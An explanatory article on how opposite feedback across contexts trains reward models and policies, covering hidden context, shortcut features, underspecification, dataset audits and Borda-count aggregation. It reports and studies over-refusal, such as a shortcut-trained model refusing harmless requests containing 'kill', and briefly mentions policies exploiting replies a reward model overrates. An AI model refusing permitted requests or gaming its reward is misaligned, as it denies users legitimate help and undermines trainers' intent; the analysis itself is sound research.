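# What models learn when the same action gets opposite feedback in different contexts

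## How feedback trains a model, and when feedback conflicts

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on feedback. A paid labeller, or sometimes another AI model, judges the assistant's replies, and training makes the approved kind of reply more likely. But approval often depends on the situation. For example, the assistant should refuse to help a user poison a neighbour, but it should answer a user who asks which houseplants are poisonous to cats. The training data therefore contain both approved and disapproved refusals, and the model has to learn what distinguishes them. It may learn the distinction its trainers had in mind, or a different one that happened to coincide with it in the training data.

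Context here means everything about a situation other than the action itself, including the request, its wording and format, the user, the labeller and the labeller's instructions. The model receives only some of this as input text.

### The training methods

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text from the internet, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to make it answer requests. Trainers collect requests with good example replies, and the model learns to reproduce those replies piece by piece. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that trainers leave the request out of the error they minimise, so the model learns to write replies and not requests. If some of the example replies are refusals, the model learns to refuse, and it has to work out when to do so from the requests alone.

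Comparisons are the other main kind of feedback. A labeller sees one request with two replies and picks the better one, which is easier than writing a good reply. Many labelling tools also have the labeller rate how much better it is, but according to Lambert, training often uses only which reply was picked.

A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that it gives a single number $r(x, y)$ for a reply $y$ to a request $x$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a labeller prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$:

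$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(g), \qquad g = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Adding ten points to the score of every reply to a given request changes none of the predicted probabilities, so a high score means only that a reply is better than the alternatives.

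The policy is the model that produces the replies. In the next stage it writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores well. Left alone, this process tends to find odd replies that the reward model overrates, so trainers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

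where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of the replies have moved and $\beta$ sets the price of moving them. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose that only two replies are possible, that the starting model refuses one time in ten, and that the refusal scores two points more than the answer. With $\beta = 1$ the policy ends up refusing 45% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it refuses 86% of the time. Whichever feature of the request earned the refusal those two points now drives the policy's behaviour.

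Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. The last formula gives the best policy for a set of scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts it to get the scores a policy implies, which are $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a constant for each request. The constant cancels when two replies to the same request are compared. Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives an error that trainers can reduce by adjusting the policy directly. Each step raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other one, with the largest changes where the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run, but it has to fit the same choices from the same text as a reward model does, so it doesn't resolve conflicting feedback.

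Large developers now add further stages, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Few programs can check whether a refusal was warranted, so models still learn that judgement mostly from examples and preferences.

### Three kinds of conflict

Labels can disagree even when the inputs are identical. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days. Over 75 repeats, they chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the remaining judgments may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other side. Training that records only the winner gives slight preferences as much weight as strong ones, even though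 the slight ones were less consistent. No rule can fit two opposite labels on the same input, so the best a reward model can do is predict how often each label occurs.

In other cases, feedback conflicts because it depends on information that is missing from the input of the model being trained. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information hidden context. It gives the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users vote on whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. Most of the users are well off and vote no. Income explains the votes, but the reward model never receives that information, so the chatbot ends up telling everybody less about the grant.

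Labelling instructions can have the same effect. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labellers ranked each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the model was asked how to become a serial killer, one reply was fuller and better organised, so it should win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* keeps the two sets of labels apart, but pooling them without recording the criterion would give the pair opposite labels with nothing in the data to explain why. Smaller changes can matter too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short drives in a simple vehicle game with fixed points for good and bad outcomes. Changing only the wording of the question shifted people's choices in some settings but not all.

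The labeller's background is another obvious candidate for hidden context. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) looks at 2,885 comparisons on which two expert labellers agreed with each other and two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. That figure alone doesn't settle whether expertise is hidden context or the labels are just noisy, because each group had only two labellers per comparison. If every labeller, expert or not, picked the more popular side 82% of the time, about 9% of such comparisons would be reversed by chance, leaving ties aside.

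Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as hidden context, treating it as another unseen variable in the labeller's mind. This is mathematically neat, but separating error from other hidden context is useful when repairing a dataset, because trainers can add a labeller's group or instructions to the model's input, but not a passing mood.

When the reason for the opposite labels is already in the input, the context is visible, and only then can the model learn a correct conditional rule directly from what it reads. The Bradley-Terry formula shows what such a rule requires. Split the score into three parts:

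$$r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)$$

The term $a(x)$ depends only on the request, so it adds the same amount to both replies and cancels out. The term $b(y)$ depends only on the reply, so it favours refusals on every request or on none. Only $c(x, y)$, which depends on both, can make a refusal win on one request and lose on another. The model must therefore base $c$ on some feature of the request. Any feature that sorts the requests correctly fits the labels, so the labels don't show which one the trainers meant.

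Trainers can sometimes make hidden context visible. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposes first stating the context in words, then modelling the preference within it. It comes with datasets in which the preferred reply reverses when the stated context changes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the reward model the user's stored memories along with the request and the reply.

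Context that is missing from a model's input tends to leave traces in the text. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the AI company Anthropic collected data through two separate tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which the researchers could then treat as the rejected reply. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), sums up the labelling criterion as more helpful or more harmless "depending on the task at hand". If the two datasets are merged, the model isn't told which task a request came from. But a request written to provoke the model seldom reads like a request for help with a cover letter, so the model can often infer the task. This helps it fit the labels, and it also teaches the model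 to attend to where a request came from.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, each between a refusal and an answer to the same request. In 400 of them the request is harmful and the labellers preferred the refusal. In the other 600 the request is harmless and they preferred the answer. The word "kill" occurs in 380 of the harmful requests and 12 of the harmless ones. All 400 harmful requests came from a team hired to attack the model, whose software gave them a shared format that none of the harmless requests has. These numbers are made up, but collecting harmful requests separately is common, as the Anthropic data show.

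Here is how three simple rules do on the 1,000 labels:

| Rule | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Labels fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the request is harmful | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuse if the violent word occurs | 20 | 12 | 96.8% |
| Refuse if the format is that of the first source | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Harmfulness is the intended feature, which the trainers want the model to use when deciding whether to refuse or answer. The word and the format are shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the intended one in the training data and that the model uses instead of it or alongside it. The term shortcut learning goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped a range of known failures under it. The paper illustrates them with a network that told stars from moons by their position in the picture,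 because position and shape were correlated in all its training images.

The word rule fits the labels slightly worse than the intended rule, but only 32 labels count against it. A reward model that ignores the request and always gives refusals a 40% chance of winning has an average error (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice) of 0.67. A model that uses only the violent word has an error of 0.14. Anything it then learns about actual harm can account for at most that remaining 0.14, unless the model also starts using harm in place of the word for some of its predictions.

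The data contain no evidence against the format rule, because format and harm coincide in every comparison. More labels from the same two sources would not separate them. Such data are underspecified, meaning that two or more different rules fit them equally well. Some rules that the table does not list also fit every label, such as "refuse if the request is harmful and in that format" and "refuse if it is harmful or in that format". Which of these rules the model learns depends on other things, such as which feature is easier for it to pick up.

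Testing on held-out data doesn't help either. If the developer sets aside 100 of the comparisons at random, the format rule gets 100% on those too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) define underspecification as a property of the whole training procedure, not just its data. A procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. In their experiments, models that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, performed equally well on such data but differently on tests designed to probe what they had learned.

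Now the developer releases the model, and 1,000 requests arrive that contain the violent word. Of these, 900 are harmless, from people who want to kill a frozen program or get rid of aphids. In the training data, 97% of the requests with the word were harmful, but here only 10% are. A model that follows the word rule refuses all 1,000, and refusing the 900 harmless ones is over-refusal. The model matched 96.8% of the training labels but is right on only 10% of these requests. Suppose none of the 1,000 has the attack team's format, since ordinary users don't have that team's software. A model that follows the format rule then answers everything. By simple count it does better than the word rule, with 900 correct decisions against 100, but its 100 mistakes are all answers to harmful requests.

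## Finding opposite feedback in the data and sorting its causes

In the invented dataset, the labels were known to differ because some requests were harmful and others were harmless. Real feedback data seldom come with an explanation, so an auditor has to find the opposite labels before asking what explains them. The auditor first describes how the two replies in each pair differ, such as whether one is longer, refuses, or uses a list. The next step is to estimate how much each difference changes a reply's chance of winning, separately for every dataset and every group of labellers, and to look for differences that raise the chance in some and lower it in others. Such a reversal only suggests where to look, so the auditor has to read some of the pairs behind it before naming a cause, which may lie in the labellers, their instructions, the kind of request, or simple error.

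### Measuring what each difference does to the win rate

Movva, Milli and colleagues automated most of this search in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). Their program turns each reply in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four can be active for any one pair. This limit makes each feature more likely to represent a single recognisable difference, and the feature's sign shows which reply has more of it. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate significantly with the feature's values.

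The labels come in only at the last step. For each feature $z_j$, a logistic regression estimates

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count between replies A and B. Labellers in many datasets prefer longer replies, so without the length term any feature that tends to come with long replies would get credit for their length. The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate, meaning A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more. A change of −31 points therefore means that, at equal length, the reply with the feature wins about 35% of the time and the other one about 65%.

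They ran this on seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. One was Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Another was HH-RLHF, the published form of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Four of the datasets had features about refusing:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
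|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |

Refusals lose in Chatbot Arena and Tulu 3 but win in the other two datasets when the request is harmful. The descriptions of refusal are worded differently because each dataset got its own autoencoder. To compare datasets directly on some other differences, Movva and colleagues had a language model apply the same descriptions to 10,000 response pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets.

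The researchers caution that they can't be sure any of these features causes people's choices. A model can learn a feature that merely correlates with those choices, so the figures are better evidence of what a model might learn than of what people want. For example, in the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the pairs, they found advice on renewable-energy web hosting given to a beginner who wanted to build a website. The annotators probably rejected the advice because it was irrelevant, but a reward model could still learn to mark down mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

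A second limit is that the regression doesn't include the request. The researchers left it out because adding its embedding didn't improve their predictions. But a regression on replies alone averages over all the requests, so it can find a preference that reverses between requests within a dataset only if the autoencoder happens to learn a separate feature for, say, engaging with violent requests. The features also recover, on average, only 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance, and only 30% in HH-RLHF.

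*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. A language model decides which reply in a pair shows more of a trait from a prepared list, and the program compares those decisions with the human choices. The resulting score, called strength, multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait separates the two replies. In 10,000 English-language conversations from Chatbot Arena, refusing scored −0.05. This is consistent with the much larger drop of 31 points, because multiplying −0.31 by the 16% of pairs that have the refusal feature also gives −0.05. The samples and detectors differ, so the exact match is partly luck. An auditor who sorts traits by strength can easily miss one that matters a great deal in only a few pairs, as refusal usually does.

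Findeis and colleagues also compared groups of labellers on the same pairs, using MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and an AI model judged each pair. Even the traits on which the groups differed most had the same sign in every group, so in this dataset expertise changed how strongly people favoured a trait but not whether they favoured it. Greater length, for instance, scored 0.30 and 0.32 with the experts, 0.37 with both sets of non-experts and 0.38 with the AI model.

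An average can also mask opposite preferences within a single group. In Community Alignment, annotators on average strongly preferred lists to paragraphs. When Movva and colleagues let the size of the effect vary by annotator, they estimated that 18% leaned toward paragraphs.

Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF differ in their labellers, instructions and requests, so comparing them can't show which of these reversed the preference. Arena voters judge replies to their own requests. In the examples that Movva and colleagues print, they mostly wanted sexual or grotesque fiction and voted for the model that wrote it. HH-RLHF crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful replies and were told to mark the more harmful one. To isolate the effect of the instructions, one group of new labellers could judge a few hundred Arena pairs under the HH-RLHF instructions, and a second group could judge the same pairs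 under the Arena's.

### When a pooled figure shows no effect

An auditor who computes a single figure for a whole dataset may miss opposite feedback. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found refusals in 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected texts in HH-RLHF. They concluded that refusing has little effect on which reply people prefer.

Opposite effects could produce the same figure. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and reported that the helpfulness portion makes up about 73% of the data. If refusals were 3 percentage points less common among the chosen replies than among the rejected ones in this portion, and 8 points more common in the harmlessness portion, the two differences would cancel almost exactly when weighted by the size of each portion.

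Two of the features that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF are some evidence that this is happening, because they describe opposite behaviors and both lower the win rate by 14 points. One is engaging with violent or illegal requests, and the other is expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly. A broader feature, which covers apologies, refusals and pleasantries of every kind, lowers the win rate by only 3 points.

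Training results also support this. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on the helpfulness portion alone, which refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe requests in a standard test. When trained on the full dataset, the same models refused 44% to 63% of the unsafe requests, along with 16% to 34% of the safe ones. Part of this rise may come from copying the preferred replies, since training began with SFT on them, but it would be surprising if refusing made no difference to the labels.

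The 72–73% figure is also far too high. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the preferred replies in the harmlessness portion, where refusals should be most common. Only 11.8% were proper refusals or helpful explanations of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, producing nonsense, repeating the question or replying that it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The detector must therefore be counting other things as refusals. It may have processed whole conversations, which would fit the average length of about 950 characters that Oprea and Bâra report. In that case, the refusal rates would be nearly equal whatever the labellers preferred, because the two conversations in a pair are identical up to the last reply.

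None of these studies gives the win rate of refusals separately for each portion, so the cancellation remains likely and unproved. It would be cheap to test. Let $d$ be 1 if only reply A refuses, −1 if only reply B does, and 0 otherwise. Let $s$ be 1 for pairs from the harmlessness portion and 0 for the rest. Then fit

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\beta d + \theta\, d s + \gamma\, \ell)$$

The effect of refusing is $\beta$ in the helpfulness portion and $\beta + \theta$ in the harmlessness portion. If these have opposite signs, the effect reverses between the two portions, which the pooled figure doesn't show. The same regression works for any other recorded context, such as labeller group or topic.

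### Disagreement over the same pair

Comparing datasets or parts of them can't reveal opposite labels on the same pair. That requires several people's judgments of each pair, and most published datasets keep only the majority's choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the better reply and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that standard, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

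The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request, with each reply following a valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
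| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so the shares don't add up to 100%. The four refusal causes together affect between 20% and 45% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, and between 4% and 8% in HelpSteer2. Some of MultiPref's requests come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains much of the gap. People disagreed surprisingly often about which of two refusals was better. A refusal can lecture the user, suggest professional help or simply decline, and a label that records only "refusal preferred" doesn't capture these differences.

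Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among annotators. The scores for two replies should ideally be close together when annotators are divided and far apart when they agree. In HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on aggregated ratings scored the replies 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. When the researchers used small score gaps to identify divided pairs, Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance on both datasets, even when trained on every individual judgment. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better. The reward model's output therefore can't replace the individual labels, and training rewards the policy about as strongly for taking one side of a split as for giving a reply that everyone liked.

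### Noise or information

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the minority labels in such data are mistakes. The standard training recipe treats them as noise around one true preference, and this noise averages out with enough labels. Some labels are plainly wrong. *RE-PO* (2025), a paper on training with unreliable preference labels, gives the example of a request to classify a text with one number and nothing else. The reply marked as preferred gives the right number but then adds a string of unrelated problems and solutions. The algorithm assigns that label a confidence of 0.037 and nearly ignores it in training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also models reversed labels as corruption, with a probability of reversal that depends on the pair.

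Random errors do less damage than one might expect. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF and found that halving the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies took swapping 16% of the labels for one reward model and 33% for a larger one. The scores also followed length more closely as the noise grew. Even with half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preference, the model still ranked replies partly by length.

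Other research instead traces disagreement to the labellers themselves. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite a 2022 finding by Sap and colleagues that annotators' beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a similar result for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. In its own study of mental health, experts disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks. If disagreement follows from who the labeller is or how they were trained, more labels from the same mix of people won't average it away. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore urges developers to publish every annotator's choices. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that collecting diverse opinions achieves little if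 the pipeline still picks one acceptable reply as the target.

Zhang and colleagues accept the information view and attribute most disagreement to individual taste. But they inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators or having them judge the same pairs again. A disagreement that looks like a difference in taste may instead come from annotators whose own answers change from day to day.

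In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent feedback in two datasets where the same person had rated near-identical items on a 100-point scale. They counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found this in 20% of the item pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems.

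They sort labels into four types, each with its own treatment:

- Some people have no opinion and answer anyway, as with the greeting. Trainers should exclude these labels or give them less weight.
- Some people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Here the question needs improving.
- Some labels reflect a misread task, which calls for clearer instructions or better screening.
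- The rest are real preferences, and only for these does it make sense to ask how to represent a variety of views.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But the measure itself could create part of the pattern. Annotators who distinguish between degrees of harm have more room to be inconsistent than those who give every alarming request 100, so filtering may remove the people who draw distinctions. The researchers say they don't know whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

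Repeated labels offer a way to divide a disagreement between the two views. Suppose labeller $i$ chooses reply A with probability $p_i$ on each occasion. Let $W$ be the chance that one labeller gives two different answers on two occasions, and $B$ the chance that two different labellers disagree. Averaged over labellers,

$$B - W = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

If all labellers are equally unsure, the variance is zero and they disagree with each other as often as with themselves. Any excess of $B$ over $W$ measures stable differences between labellers. For example, with $B = 40\%$ and $W = 30\%$, most of the disagreement comes from labellers being inconsistent with themselves, but their probabilities still differ, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Labellers who remember their first answer will look more stable than they are, so the repeats should come some days apart.

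This test can't distinguish labellers who want different things from labellers who understood the instruction differently, a limitation Ghafouri and colleagues point out for consistency checks in general. If one labeller always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "supportive", each is consistent and the two disagree reliably, though they may want the same thing from an assistant. Finding that out takes interviews or written reasons, and a questionnaire about general priorities is a poor replacement. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants called important with how they rated 29,347 replies. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were tied to the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it did mention. Participants' comments on particular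 conversations were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight.

### Choosing a remedy

Relabelling suits cases where the trainers have a settled rule and the labels contradict it. Movva and colleagues tried it on Chatbot Arena by swapping the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, in which one reply typically refused and the other produced unsafe content. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right reply on 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard benchmark, where guessing would get 25%. When trained with the swapped labels, it picked the right reply on 46.2%, and its accuracy on everything else, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

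Swapping the labels is quick because the feature identifies the relevant pairs, but it doesn't always correct an error. The Arena voters knew what they wanted, and swapping their votes replaces their judgment with the developer's. That is defensible for dangerous content but harder to defend for a story that some users find distasteful, so somebody should read the pairs before swapping them. The swapped pairs may also mostly concern one narrow subject, such as sexual fiction. A model can then fit the new labels by refusing sexual fiction and learn little about harm in general.

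Dropping a pair makes sense when its labels carry no information, as with ratings of a greeting, or when nobody can say what the right label would be. It can also make sense to drop divisive items from tests. Zhang and colleagues searched a benchmark in which an AI judge scores replies, and read the 50 requests their model marked as most divisive. In 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favoured the complying reply every time. A model that refuses such requests on principle would lose points, so the researchers recommend removing these items from general benchmarks.

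The same step is riskier in training data, because the disputed requests are often the ones that show where the boundary lies. Automatic filters add to the risk. They can flag a label as an error because the rest of the data predict the opposite, but labels from a small group with a different, consistent standard would look the same. Some filtering happens before an auditor sees the data. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to get them from the dataset's makers.

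Keeping the disagreement is right when it comes from stable differences in taste or values. This means storing every label with an identifier for the labeller, and training on all of them. Labelling costs more because each pair needs several judgments, and the method leaves open what the policy should do when it has to give everybody the same reply. Adapting to each user could address this, but the gains so far are small. Movva and colleagues let their model learn each person's taste for paragraphs or lists from up to 16 conversations, which improved its predictions by about one percentage point. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues gained at most 0.13 points from personal information and 1.11 points from a better model of what people prefer in general.

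When the opposite labels come from different instructions, sources or kinds of request, the best remedy is to record the context. Each label is correct in its own setting, so relabelling would make correct labels wrong and dropping them would discard good data. Adding columns for the instruction, source and labeller group takes almost no work during data collection, but recovering that information afterwards may be impossible. HH-RLHF still has its two portions marked, so a trainer can include in the reward model's input which question the labeller was answering. But a request from an ordinary user has no such mark, so the trainer has to decide which of the two standards applies.

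## When the reason for the opposite labels is hidden from the model

If nobody recorded who made each label or under which instructions, the reward model has to give a single score to a reply that some labellers liked and others disliked. Suppose 70% of the labels favour reply A over reply B for the same request. The Bradley-Terry model fits this 70/30 split exactly when A scores ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points, more than B. The disagreement is not lost at this stage, because the split can be calculated from the gap between the scores.

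Training then multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $e^{0.85/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When $\beta$ is below 1, a model that started out giving the two replies equally often ends up favouring A more strongly than the vote did. With $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is $(7/3)^{10}$, about 4,800, so the model gives B about once in 4,800 attempts. With $\beta = 0.5$ it would give B 16% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ it would give B 30% of the time, the same as the vote.

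That last match depends on the starting model giving A and B equal probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of replies and found that the starting model very often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's joint probability, perhaps because the replies differed in length. If the starting model makes B 99 times as likely as A, the policy with $\beta = 1$ still produces B 98% of the time, although 70% of the labellers preferred A. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces A 98% of the time.

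Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for policies that almost entirely ignore a minority's preference. To prevent it, they replaced the drift penalty with a bonus for varied replies, which makes the policy's probabilities match the reward model's. One small model trained this way produced very improbable text, so they limited the bonus to replies that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This version reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% to 41% compared with standard training. Matching the split in preferences suits questions of taste, but it is a poor goal for dangerous requests, because if 30% of people preferred that the model help, it would help 30% of the time.

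### Training ranks replies by Borda count

With more than two replies, the scores have to summarise several votes at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparison training then ranks the replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of a reply is its average chance of winning against the $n$ replies in the set, where a comparison with itself counts as one half:

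$$B(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

To see why, consider what happens when training adjusts a single score. Raising $r(y)$ raises the predicted chance that $y$ wins each of its comparisons. The fit stops improving once the predicted wins, averaged over all the comparisons, equal the actual ones:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = B(y)$$

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) complete the proof in one line. The left-hand side of the equation is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to votes that differ for hidden reasons.

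In an invented example, the possible responses are a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. In 60% of the labels, that is the order from most to least preferred, and in the other 40% the order is reversed.

| Reply | Wins against full | Wins against cautious | Wins against refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 |
| Cautious answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
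| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.433 |

The full answer has the higher best-fitting score. The gap is only 0.27 points, but with $\beta = 0.1$ a policy that starts out neutral ends up giving the full answer 93% of the time.

Suppose that the 60% group values the full answer at 1, the cautious one at 0.8 and the refusal at 0. For the 40% group the full answer is dangerous, so they value it at −5, the cautious answer at 0.8 and the refusal at 1. The average values are then −1.4 for the full answer, 0.8 for the cautious one and 0.4 for the refusal, so the full answer, which training picked, is the worst of the three. The labels contain only the order of preference, so a value of −5 has the same effect on training as a mild dislike. If the 40% group had valued the full answer at 0.7, every label would be the same, but the full answer would be the best choice, with an average of 0.88.

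Because the same labels are compatible with both sets of values, no training method could get both cases right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm that takes only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it gets. They also note that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every reply, as lapses of attention might, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Refusals probably don't meet this condition, because a refusal can be just right for one person and useless to another, while a spelling mistake bothers everyone about equally.

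The Borda count also depends on which replies the developer chose to compare. Suppose 51% of labellers rank the replies, from best to worst, as full, cautious, refusal, and 49% rank them as cautious, refusal, full. The full answer beats each of the others by 51 to 49. The cautious answer nearly ties with the full one and wins every comparison with the refusal, so it has the higher Borda count, at 0.663 against 0.507. Without refusals in the comparisons, the full answer would come first. The order switches when refusals make up 2% of the replies sampled. Sampling from a model that refuses slightly more often can therefore reverse the ranking of the full and cautious answers.

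Near-copies have the same effect, because ten paraphrases of one refusal count as ten replies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that groups similar replies and gives less weight to those in crowded groups, though someone still has to decide which replies are similar enough to group together.

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of replies before training. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, so the reward model ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the 51/49 example, the full answer wins both of its contests and comes first, whether or not refusals are present. Training on the individual votes would have put the cautious answer first.

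Borda counts can also reward labellers for misreporting their preferences. In the first example, the 40% group could pretend to prefer the cautious answer to the refusal. This would raise the cautious answer's count to 0.633, above the full answer's 0.567, and the group would avoid the reply it likes least. Paid labellers have little reason to do this, but people rating an assistant they use themselves might.

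All of this assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each reply independently of the others. In a real reward model, the same parameters produce all the scores, so improving the fit on some comparisons can worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can rank a reply below one that every labeller liked less.

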